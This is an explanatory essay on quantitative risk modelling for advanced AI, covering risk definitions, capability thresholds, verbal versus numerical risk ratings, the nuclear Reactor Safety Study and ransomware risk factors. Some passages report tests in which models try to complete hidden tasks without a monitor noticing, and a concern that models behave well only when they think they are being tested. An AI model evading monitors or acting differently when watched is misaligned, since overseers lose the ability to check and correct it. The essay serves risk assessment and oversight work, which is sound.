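# Quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI and the use of expert judgement

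## What a risk model is and what it adds to capability tests

Quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI means describing, step by step, how an AI system could lead to serious harm, and assigning a probability or a quantity to each step. Its methods come from nuclear power, aviation, finance and other fields where engineers and regulators have long had to make decisions about very rare disasters. The practice is new in AI, where frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly judge danger by testing what a system can do. These tests are informative, but several more steps must happen before a dangerous ability harms anyone, and a risk model covers those steps.

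### Three questions

People use the word "risk" in so many senses that a Society for Risk Analysis committee gave up trying to define it after four years and advised authors to explain their own usage (Kaplan, 1997, *The Words of Risk Analysis*). AI risk modellers have adopted the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad are the consequences if it happens?

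One set of answers makes a triplet (s, p, x): a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the whole list of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

In Kaplan's later example, the scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental problems and minor harm to the firm's reputation. The consequences can therefore have several parts, measured in different units. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, defines risk more briefly as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition for frontier AI to the broader management definition, which covers unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones.

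People often reduce risk to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death give the same product, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. The product is an average, so it hides the rare catastrophes that people are usually worried about.

A harder objection to the first question is that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American assessment of nuclear plants, complained that the analysis therefore left out whatever nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but noted that the objection applies equally to any alternative to building reactors, since someone would have to list its risks too. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list, with its own probability. Nothing in that category has happened yet, or it would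 already be on the list. For a type of machine that has been operating for decades, this is some evidence that the probability is low, but for an AI model released last month it is very little.

Risk also depends on what the person assessing it knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said there was no risk in reaching for his mail, and given what he knew, he would have been right. Similarly, a developer that has seen its own test results and an outsider who has not can assign different risks to the same system without either making a mistake.

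### Hazard, scenario, factor, uplift

Kaplan and Garrick use the example of crossing an ocean. The ocean is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm that exists whether or not anyone sails. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They express this as a rough equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, which implies that safeguards can make risk as small as one likes but never zero. The *harm* is drowning. A *risk scenario* is one chain of events that ends in that harm. For example, a rower sets out, a storm comes up, the boat fills, and no ship passes in time. Each quantity in the chain that needs its own estimate, such as the number of crossings a year or the chance that a boat fills in a storm, is a *risk factor*.

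Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a ransomware scenario, the hazard is an AI model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software, and the harm is the money that small firms lose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the non-profit SaferAI, builds such scenarios from four kinds of factor: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely each tactic in the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The calculation below uses made-up numbers.

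| Risk factor | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups running this attack | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of spreading through it, once in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then locking the files and getting paid | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Average damage per year** | **$60 million** | **$192 million** |

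The $60 million is the *baseline risk*, estimated for attackers who have no useful help from AI. *Uplift* is the change from AI assistance, either in one factor or in the total. Here, attempts per group double, and the total rises by $132 million a year, to 3.2 times the baseline. The bottom row is an average, so it has the weakness that Kaplan and Garrick complained of. A full model gives each factor a range and calculates the spread of the result.

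*Marginal risk* is a narrower idea. It is the harm that one system adds to a world that already contains everything else, including rival AI systems. If criminals can already get nearly the same help from a free model, the uplift from AI as a whole is still $132 million, but the marginal risk of the newest release may be close to zero. A developer and a regulator could argue over these two figures for a long time without noticing that the figures measure different things.

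A baseline for measuring how much a model helps needs a date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI measuring help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measuring against a world without generative AI. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model that offers far more help than the tools of 2021 could offer only a little more than the models of 2023.

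### How developers judge risk now

Most frontier developers make conditional safety commitments, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "if-then". If a model passes a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company must bring in stricter safeguards. That level is called a *capability threshold*. METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies in December 2025, and nine of the policies contained such thresholds.

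OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* starts with a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report covers the protections. An internal committee then reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and advises the company's leadership on release.

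In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the upper level, the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to break into many "well-protected systems" without a person directing each step. The company therefore called for stronger safeguards, which included limiting the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president have since proposed that every company prove its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit.

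### What the threshold leaves out

The finding about Astra is alarming, but it covers only part of the ransomware table. It bears on the chance of getting into a network and perhaps on the chance of spreading through it. It doesn't show how many criminal groups would get hold of such a model, how often they would attack, or what a successful attack would cost the victim. The phrase "well-protected systems" gives some information about defences, but not whether a given firm will fix a flaw within a day or leave it for a year.

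These gaps can matter more than the capability. In the made-up table, the extra groups and extra attempts multiply the damage by 2.4, while the better chance of breaking in multiplies it by only 1.33. Most of the uplift comes from criminals' choices, which no test of the model measures. If small firms use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws, and the chance of a break-in falls to 0.2, annual damage with AI help is $96 million instead of $192 million, even though the model's test score is the same.

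Restricting the strongest features to a few testers mainly reduces the number of attackers. The capability test does not measure that number, so we can't tell from the test how much risk the restriction removes. Safeguards also have drawbacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and Axios reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work by mistake. Deciding whether safeguards are worth these drawbacks requires an estimate of the harm they prevent.

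METR notes that developers' capability thresholds draw on threat models, which describe plausible routes from an AI system to a catastrophe. A developer uses these scenarios to decide where to set each threshold. It then first checks whether each new model's capability has crossed the threshold, and gives less attention to the attackers, the defences and the damage. This lets a company run the tests before release and act on the results without estimating how many criminals there are. It has little need for that estimate when the result is clear and the safeguard is cheap.

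Test results are often unclear, though. Anthropic reports that its models have come close to thresholds and that it could not tell whether they had passed them. It gives biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial with human participants did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. It has since begun to publish Risk Reports, which are meant to explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together and to assess the overall level of risk. These reports are a step towards a risk model, although they need not express that level as a number.

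### Benchmarks, forecasts and safety cases

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a score at the end. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, put its relation to a risk model plainly: capability scores are inputs to the model and cannot be its output. A modeller can use a score as a *risk indicator*, something measurable from which to estimate a risk factor, such as the chance of getting into a network. The translation from one to the other is itself a piece of guesswork that somebody has to defend. (Touzet and colleagues mostly work at SaferAI, as do Murray and colleagues, so the sharpest criticism of capability thresholds here comes from people who are building the alternative.)

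A *forecast* can be a single number, such as "a 3% chance of an AI-assisted attack costing over $1 billion before 2030". It may be a good forecast, and people can eventually check it against events, but it doesn't show the steps behind the number. Two forecasters can agree on 3% while one expects many attempts against strong defences and the other expects a few attempts against weak ones, so they should favour different safeguards. Building a risk model requires them to write down the steps, so that a critic can challenge one factor and see how much the total changes.

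A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from that conclusion and works down through the claims that have to hold for it to be true, whereas a risk model starts from a hazard and follows events forward to the harm. Murray and colleagues would use risk estimates as evidence inside a safety case, for instance to support the claim that the developer has found and estimated all the main hazards. They also cite researchers who attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case, so Touzet and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they say that safety cases do not aim to estimate likelihood and severity at all. One difficulty with attaching probabilities is that small doubts about each claim add up. If a conclusion rests on ten independent claims and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only about 90% certain.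 Murray and colleagues admit that their own method partly shares this difficulty.

### The two parts of the work

Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into *scenario building*, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and *risk estimation*, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. In the ransomware table, the row labels come from scenario building and the figures from risk estimation. Each part is weak without the other, because people who estimate without scenarios tend to put numbers on whatever is easy to measure, while people who stop at scenarios can't weigh the risk against the cost of a safeguard or compare it with a *risk threshold*, a limit on acceptable risk stated in likelihood and severity.

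Writing the row labels mostly requires knowing how attacks work, but many of the figures have to come from experts. This is because few recorded harms can yet be traced clearly to AI assistance, and there are no statistics on attacks that nobody has carried out. Kaplan and Garrick regarded probability as the proper tool when data is scarce, and the people best placed to estimate a step's probability are those who know that step.

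## Why put numbers on the risk

Most public judgements about dangerous AI use words such as "low" or "unlikely" rather than numbers. Regulators have begun to ask for more. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods.

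The case for using numbers has four premises. People interpret verbal ratings differently. Numbers make an assessor's assumptions explicit. They let a decision-maker weigh a risk against a benefit or the cost of a safeguard. Finally, events can show that a number was wrong, which can improve the next estimate. Each premise is more complicated than it sounds. Advocates of quantification like to cite the history of nuclear power, but their critics can draw on it too.

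### How people read probability words

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. He tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which proposes fixed meanings for such words. "Probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points.

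Later experiments found the same problem. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, another CIA analyst, describes a test in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to a list of probability phrases. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about the rest.

Publishing a dictionary of probability words, as Kent wanted, does not always stop readers from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defined "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. Many answers fell outside the official ranges, even when the volunteers could consult the definitions. The answers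 agreed better with those ranges when the sentences included the numbers next to the words.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that a number implies more knowledge than an analyst has. This is a good argument against giving a single figure, but a weak one against giving a range. An analyst who knows only that the probability is between 20% and 80% can say so, and the reader then learns how little the analyst knows. If the analyst writes "serious possibility" instead, each reader picks a figure without noticing.

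### From "very low" to "low"

A good current test is how Anthropic rates its own models for *alignment risk*, the risk that a model acting against its developers' intentions will cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, based its argument on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low", and added that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk "low".

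The documents don't show that Opus 5.5 is the more dangerous model, though someone who compared only these two cards would probably conclude that it is. Anthropic changed the rating in between, in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, gives the report's publication date as 14 August. The report covers Claude Mythos 5, which the company had rated "very low" in June, so the same model moved from one rating to the other.

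Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its verbal risk rating because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave. The company believed that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation", so the change in rating mostly reflects a loss of confidence.

A loss of confidence can be a good reason to raise a risk estimate. In a made-up example, an assessor thinks it 90% likely that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and 10% likely that it is 1 in 100, which gives an overall chance of 0.19%. After some worrying incidents, she raises the second possibility from 10% to 30%, and the overall chance rises to 0.37%. She still thinks 1 in 1,000 is the more likely figure, but her overall estimate has nearly doubled. Because she used numbers, a reader could see what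 had changed and by how much. Anthropic gave its readers the reason for its own change but not the size.

Before August, Anthropic had already kept the label "very low" while its own view of the risk rose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's summer 2025 models. Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the fuller wording of the rating for Opus 5, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

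The two labels are also easy to confuse. The summary of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) later corrected to "very low" to match the body of the document. Numbers can be misprinted too, but in August the same one-word difference reflected a considered change in the company's view of catastrophic risk.

A reader can infer from this that Anthropic was less confident in September than in July because of test incidents, but not that Opus 5.5 is riskier than Opus 5, or whether the company's estimate grew by half or a hundredfold. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attaches no probability to "low". Readers can't safely borrow a scale from elsewhere, because the American intelligence agencies' current standard defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, which is far too high a chance of catastrophe to call very low. If the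 186-page Risk Report defines the term, someone who reads only a summary on release day won't see the definition.

Readers need the reason for a change in a risk estimate as well as the figures. The cards explained that the company had changed its mind because of incidents rather than a new model. In this respect, two bare percentages would have been worse, because they would have shown only that the estimate had moved.

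### How a matrix can misrank risks

Organisations often try to make verbal ratings more systematic with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating or a colour. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which uses standard scores to place pandemics, cyber attacks and other threats on a single grid.

Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. In a made-up example similar to one of his, a firm calls a hazard likely if its yearly chance is above 50%, and severe if the damage would exceed $500,000. The firm rates a hazard "low" if it is neither likely nor severe, and "medium" if it is one or the other. A flood with a 40% chance of doing $400,000 of damage is "low", while a theft with a 60% chance of costing $100,000 is "medium".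 But the flood costs $160,000 a year on average and the theft only $60,000, so a firm that deals with "medium" risks first will spend its money on the smaller risk first.

This kind of mistake is most common when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Cox found that a risk matrix can then do worse than ranking risks at random. This is a concern when matrices are used for catastrophic risks, which are nearly all rare and severe. He also found that a single cell can contain risks of very different sizes, as Anthropic's "very low" rating did.

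Cox ranks risks by average loss, which, as Kaplan and Garrick complained, hides rare catastrophes. Someone who fears ruin more than ordinary losses would rank them differently, but would still need the underlying likelihoods and damages, which a coloured cell no longer contains. A committee can fill in a risk matrix in an afternoon, and it is a quick way to sort a long list when the differences are huge, but it is a poor tool for choosing between risks of similar size.

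### Opening the assumptions to audit

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) criticizes assessors of AI systems for often failing to document the assumptions behind their safety claims. A false assumption about how a system behaves may invalidate the whole assessment, and outsiders can't check assumptions that assessors don't write down.

A report can state its assumptions without quantifying them. Anthropic's Risk Report sets out its argument as eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and a critic can challenge any one of them. This is better than a bare verdict, but the critic can't easily work out how much the verdict should change if the challenge succeeds.

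One of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting without being caught. Anthropic tests this with LinuxArena, where a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against an older monitor. Anthropic judged that the claim was not significantly weaker. That may be right, but it is unclear how high the success rate would have to be to weaken the claim, or how a weaker claim would affect the "low" risk rating. In a numerical model, a critic could change 15% to 22% and see how much the risk estimate changed.

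Probabilities are also hard to multiply when they are expressed in words. According to the headings of the Risk Report, it is "very unlikely" that the models have severe and pervasive undiscovered misalignment, and the resulting catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these as 5% and 60%, and get a 2% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might take them as 0.1% and 80%, and get 0.02%. Both would believe they had accepted the company's argument, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

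The weakness of this premise is that outsiders can check a number only if they can check the calculation behind it. A company that publishes "0.1%" without its working gives them less to examine than Anthropic did with its eight claims. Even a published calculation can be so long and tangled that few people have the skill and time to check it.

### Weighing risks against benefits and safeguards

Anthropic set the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 with a wide safety margin and acknowledges in the model's card that they will block some harmless requests. Nobody can tell from the phrase "low risk" how much legitimate security work is worth blocking.

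As with OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, the developer needs to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, but a rough estimate can be enough. Suppose a filter blocks legitimate work worth $30 million a year, and experts' estimates of the damage it prevents run from $50 million to $400 million. The developer should keep the filter whichever expert is right. If the estimates run from $5 million to $400 million, the decision depends on which expert is right, but the developer now knows that it would be worth paying to narrow the lower end. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that a model with separate estimates for each step helps set priorities, because it shows where AI adds most to the harm and so where a safeguard would do most good.

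The objection is that some risks shouldn't be traded against benefits at all. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, that treats certain risks as intolerable. Governments banned these weapons outright rather than calculate an acceptable quantity. A total can also hide who gains and who is harmed. The people who profit from an AI model are mostly not those an epidemic would kill, and adding up their gains and losses doesn't make the exchange fair.

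I think this objection limits the use of numbers but doesn't remove the need for them. A ban on a kind of weapon is easy to state because the weapon is recognisable. With a general-purpose AI model, somebody must still judge whether releasing it makes the forbidden outcome likely enough to matter. Refusing to release any model with a non-zero chance of leading to that outcome would mean releasing nothing. The five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, all combine fixed requirements with probabilistic estimates.

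### Estimates that can fail

If a model were rated "low" risk and a catastrophe happened tomorrow, whoever gave the rating could reply that low-risk events do sometimes happen. Ten years without a catastrophe would not show that the rating was right, either. In both cases, nobody would learn much about how to rate the next model.

A single small probability has nearly the same problem, because an estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year could survive decades of experience even if the true figure were 1 in 2,000. Modellers can test the parts of a model sooner. If it includes the number of attempted attacks and the share that get through the first defence, they can check those figures against incident records long before a catastrophe shows that the total was wrong. Touzet and colleagues suggest comparing the parts with incident data, experiments on how much AI helps people, and forecasts. This works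 only for steps that happen often enough to be counted.

### The reactor study

Nuclear power shows how these arguments fared over several decades. American regulators at first judged reactor safety without calculating how likely a disaster was. They required a plant to withstand specified accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and relied on physical barriers to contain the radioactive material if the core was damaged. WASH-740, a 1957 government study, estimated that a severe release could kill 3,400 people but gave no firm probability of one. This approach seemed acceptable as long as the barriers were expected to hold.

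In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors could break through the barriers. Regulators could no longer claim that the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant. They had to show that such an accident was very improbable, which required estimating its probability.

The Atomic Energy Commission started the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. One technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The final report, WASH-1400, came out in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study was the first to use two techniques on a large scale. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and branches on whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could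 cause it. Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps, valves and switches fail, and used the trees to combine these rates.

The Reactor Safety Study concluded that a reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most melts would kill few people or none. It also found, less expectedly, that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated regulators' thinking. The summary for the public gave most attention to the reassuring total, comparing the risk from a hundred reactors with the risks from air crashes, dam failures and meteorites.

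Critics attacked the report for years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which became the regulator in 1975, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Rasmussen's team had claimed that their probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five. In 1978, Lewis's group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the stated margins of error were much too narrow. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty. It also found the calculations very hard to follow and said the summary described the full report poorly. But it thought the basic method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more.

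In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and announced that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it did not abandon the method. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, happened ten weeks later. Much of the core melted after a routine fault stopped the supply of water to the steam generators, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling.

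The study had not predicted this accident, and it had analysed plants of different designs. But it had given higher priority to this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island noted that American reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and concluded that on the study's own figures an accident of this type should have been expected. However, the study's headline figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years implied only a 2% chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years. One event can't establish how uncertain that figure was, but this one fits Lewis's wide margins better than Rasmussen's narrow ones.

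The accident changed regulators' minds about the method. In 1988 the commission asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used probabilistic models to do it. A new study in 1990 covered five plants and used formal expert elicitation where data was missing. In 1995, twenty years after the report, the commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the data and methods allowed, alongside the older engineering rules. Numerical safety limits were also introduced, and a later section covers them.

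The story strongly supports the second and fourth premises of the argument about AI. Rasmussen's team had written down every step, so Lewis could say what was wrong with their work and others could repair it. The story gives much less support for publishing a single total and basing a decision on it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Rasmussen could analyse a reactor part by part, because a pump has a failure rate and a plant has a known number of pumps in a known arrangement. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can break a modern AI model into parts like this, because its developers train it and do not design its internal workings. The model may also change when the developer retrains it or releases a new version. The researchers compare assessing such a model to modelling a control system that can rewrite its own logic while it runs.

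AI also lacks failure data. Hundreds of reactors use similar valves for decades, but the July and September cards quoted above came out less than two months apart. By the time there is a useful record of how one AI model fails, most of its users have moved to another. A twenty-year learning period like the nuclear regulator's would span a very large number of models.

The possible harms from a reactor are also easier to define than those from AI. Jackson and colleagues observe that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify the possible failures in advance, while general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to notice. A reactor accident ends in a release of radioactive material, and physics limits how far it spreads, but there is no complete list of the ways an AI model could do harm.

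Deliberate action may be the most important difference. The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage because it found no way to estimate the probability, but cyber attacks and engineered epidemics are deliberate from beginning to end. Criminals, unlike valves, learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. Attackers who fail a hundred times use what they learned on the next attempt, so a model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the risk.

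All this weakens the comparison more for some steps than for others. Much of a ransomware attack happens outside the AI model, in networks and payment systems whose failures have been recorded for years, so the nuclear method has data to use there. It has the least data for predicting what a new AI model will do of its own accord. The section after next covers whether such unprecedented events have usable probabilities at all.

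### What can go wrong with the numbers

Analysts usually answer a charge of false precision by publishing a range, but the ranges in the reactor study were too narrow. People also tend to leave out the range when they quote a result. A minister or journalist who remembers one thing about a 3,000-step calculation will remember the total or the comparison with meteorites.

Touzet and colleagues advocate quantification, but they warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving too much weight to a figure because it looks exact. They add that quantitative estimates are not necessarily more accurate than qualitative ones. If an expert guesses 3% because a form requires a number, the 3% is still a guess after a computer has combined it with twenty others, though the calculation may make that easier to forget.

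Putting numbers on risk also draws attention to whatever people can count. A modeller can add up the damage from ransomware in dollars. The loss of trust in public institutions after a series of attacks might matter more, but it has no agreed unit and is easy to leave out. The reactor study had no way to estimate sabotage, so in practice sabotage contributed zero to the total. A range around that total does not help, because it covers only the risks already in the calculation.

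The objection I find hardest to answer is that the people estimating the risk may have an interest in a low number. When the Atomic Energy Commission began the reactor study, it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. AI developers likewise assess products that they want to sell, and a model with many steps gives them many chances to lower the estimate slightly. Suppose that a company multiplies ten factors and lowers each one by a fifth. Each change would stay well within what experts might believe, so none would look dishonest, but together they would cut the estimated risk by almost 90%.

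Verbal ratings are open to the same pressure as numbers, and outside review only partly remedies the problem for either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the reasoning behind the "low" rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a right of veto can influence a review even if it is never used. With a numerical model, a reviewer can at least question ten factors one at a time and correct a skewed value, which isn't possible with a verbal rating. This works only if the company publishes the factors, which is a good reason for regulators to require publication.

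### What qualitative analysis does better

Someone has to think of a danger before anyone can put a number on it, and thinking of it mostly takes imagination and knowledge of how things work. Jackson and colleagues describe a body of research on catastrophic AI risk that has become sophisticated at working out scenarios but remains almost entirely qualitative. They regret that it offers no systematic way to compare the scenarios, but modellers still need this research to supply the scenarios they would compare.

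Prose is also better at expressing doubts about a whole argument. Anthropic's Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, many of its test results could be misleading at once, because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. A modeller could add a factor for this, but would have little basis for choosing its value, and readers could not see the doubt in the total as they can in a written paragraph.

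A qualitative answer is sometimes enough, for instance when the safeguard is cheap. If a model plainly can't do the first step of an attack, there is no need to estimate how well it would do the later ones. Numbers are worth the effort when the safeguard is expensive, when money for reducing two risks comes from the same budget, or when people who all call a risk "low" disagree about what to do.

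## How a risk model is built from steps

To build a risk model, a modeller must choose which chains of events to model, divide each chain into parts that someone can estimate, and link those parts to tests of AI systems. Deciding which parts to include, and how many, is harder than combining the estimates, which is mostly multiplication.

### Choosing the scenarios

AI could assist far more kinds of cyber attack than anyone can model. Murray and colleagues sort the attacks by actor, target and method. They classify actors on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). They base the targets on official American and British lists of critical sectors, such as health care and energy, and the methods on a study of real attacks in which people tried to use AI. This gives 560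 combinations of actor, target and method.

Many of these are not worth modelling. For example, hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded military networks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) kept scenarios that were realistic, had been common in the past, and gave AI a noticeable role. This left nine, including phishing by hobbyists, ransomware attacks on small firms, and espionage by states. Two pairs differ only in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

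Choosing scenarios this way favours attacks that already happen. Murray and colleagues think that is acceptable for a model covering the next twelve months, because wholly new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk in that period. The argument is weaker for longer periods. The nine scenarios also do not add up to the total risk from cyber attacks, because experts need details before they can estimate anything, and each added detail reduces the share of real attacks that a scenario covers.

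### Frequency, success and harm

The modeller then splits each scenario into frequency, success and harm. As in the earlier ransomware table, the frequency of deliberate attacks has two parts:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI might draw newcomers into crime or let existing criminals work faster, and an expert can consider these two effects separately. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attack five small firms a year, 12% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 500 attacks, 60 successes and $60 million of damage a year.

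An "attempt" has to mean the same thing in every factor. A criminal may send one phishing message to a thousand firms. If the modeller counts this as one attempt but uses the chance that a single firm falls for it, the model will understate the number of break-ins a thousandfold. In one of their models, Murray and colleagues avoid this by treating the preparation of a campaign as certain to succeed and starting the chain at the individual target.

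### Dividing success into steps

The chance of success usually combines the most steps. For cyber attacks, modellers can take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. It lists 14 *tactics*, which are goals such as getting into a network, and under each tactic, the *techniques* attackers use to achieve it.

Murray and colleagues include a tactic in a risk model only if failing at it would end the attack. They often leave out researching the victim, because an attacker who can't do it never launches the attack, and that failure already lowers the number of attempts in the model. A separate step for evading detection can count the same difficulty twice, because an attacker who has got in and spread through the network must have evaded detection so far. The modellers split a tactic into techniques when AI is likely to help with one technique more than another,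 but leave it whole when nobody knows which technique the attacker would use, which is common when the attacker is a state.

Every estimate takes up an expert's time, so modellers also don't ask how AI would change a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. This is safe for a single step, since even perfect success would raise the total damage by no more than 18%. But these increases multiply, so with three such steps AI could raise the real damage by up to 63% without changing the model's estimate.

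In the ransomware example, three steps are enough. The attacker gets into the network 50% of the time. Once in, the attacker spreads through it 40% of the time. After spreading, the attacker locks the files and collects a ransom 60% of the time. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 by 0.6 gives the 12%.

### Linking the steps to tests of AI

Each factor that AI might change then needs a risk indicator. Murray and colleagues considered more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The modellers put the tasks in order of difficulty. They then ask experts to suppose that a particular task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker using that model is to succeed at the step. The answers for about five tasks give points on a curve,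 which modellers can use to estimate the chance of success with an AI model that didn't exist when the experts answered.

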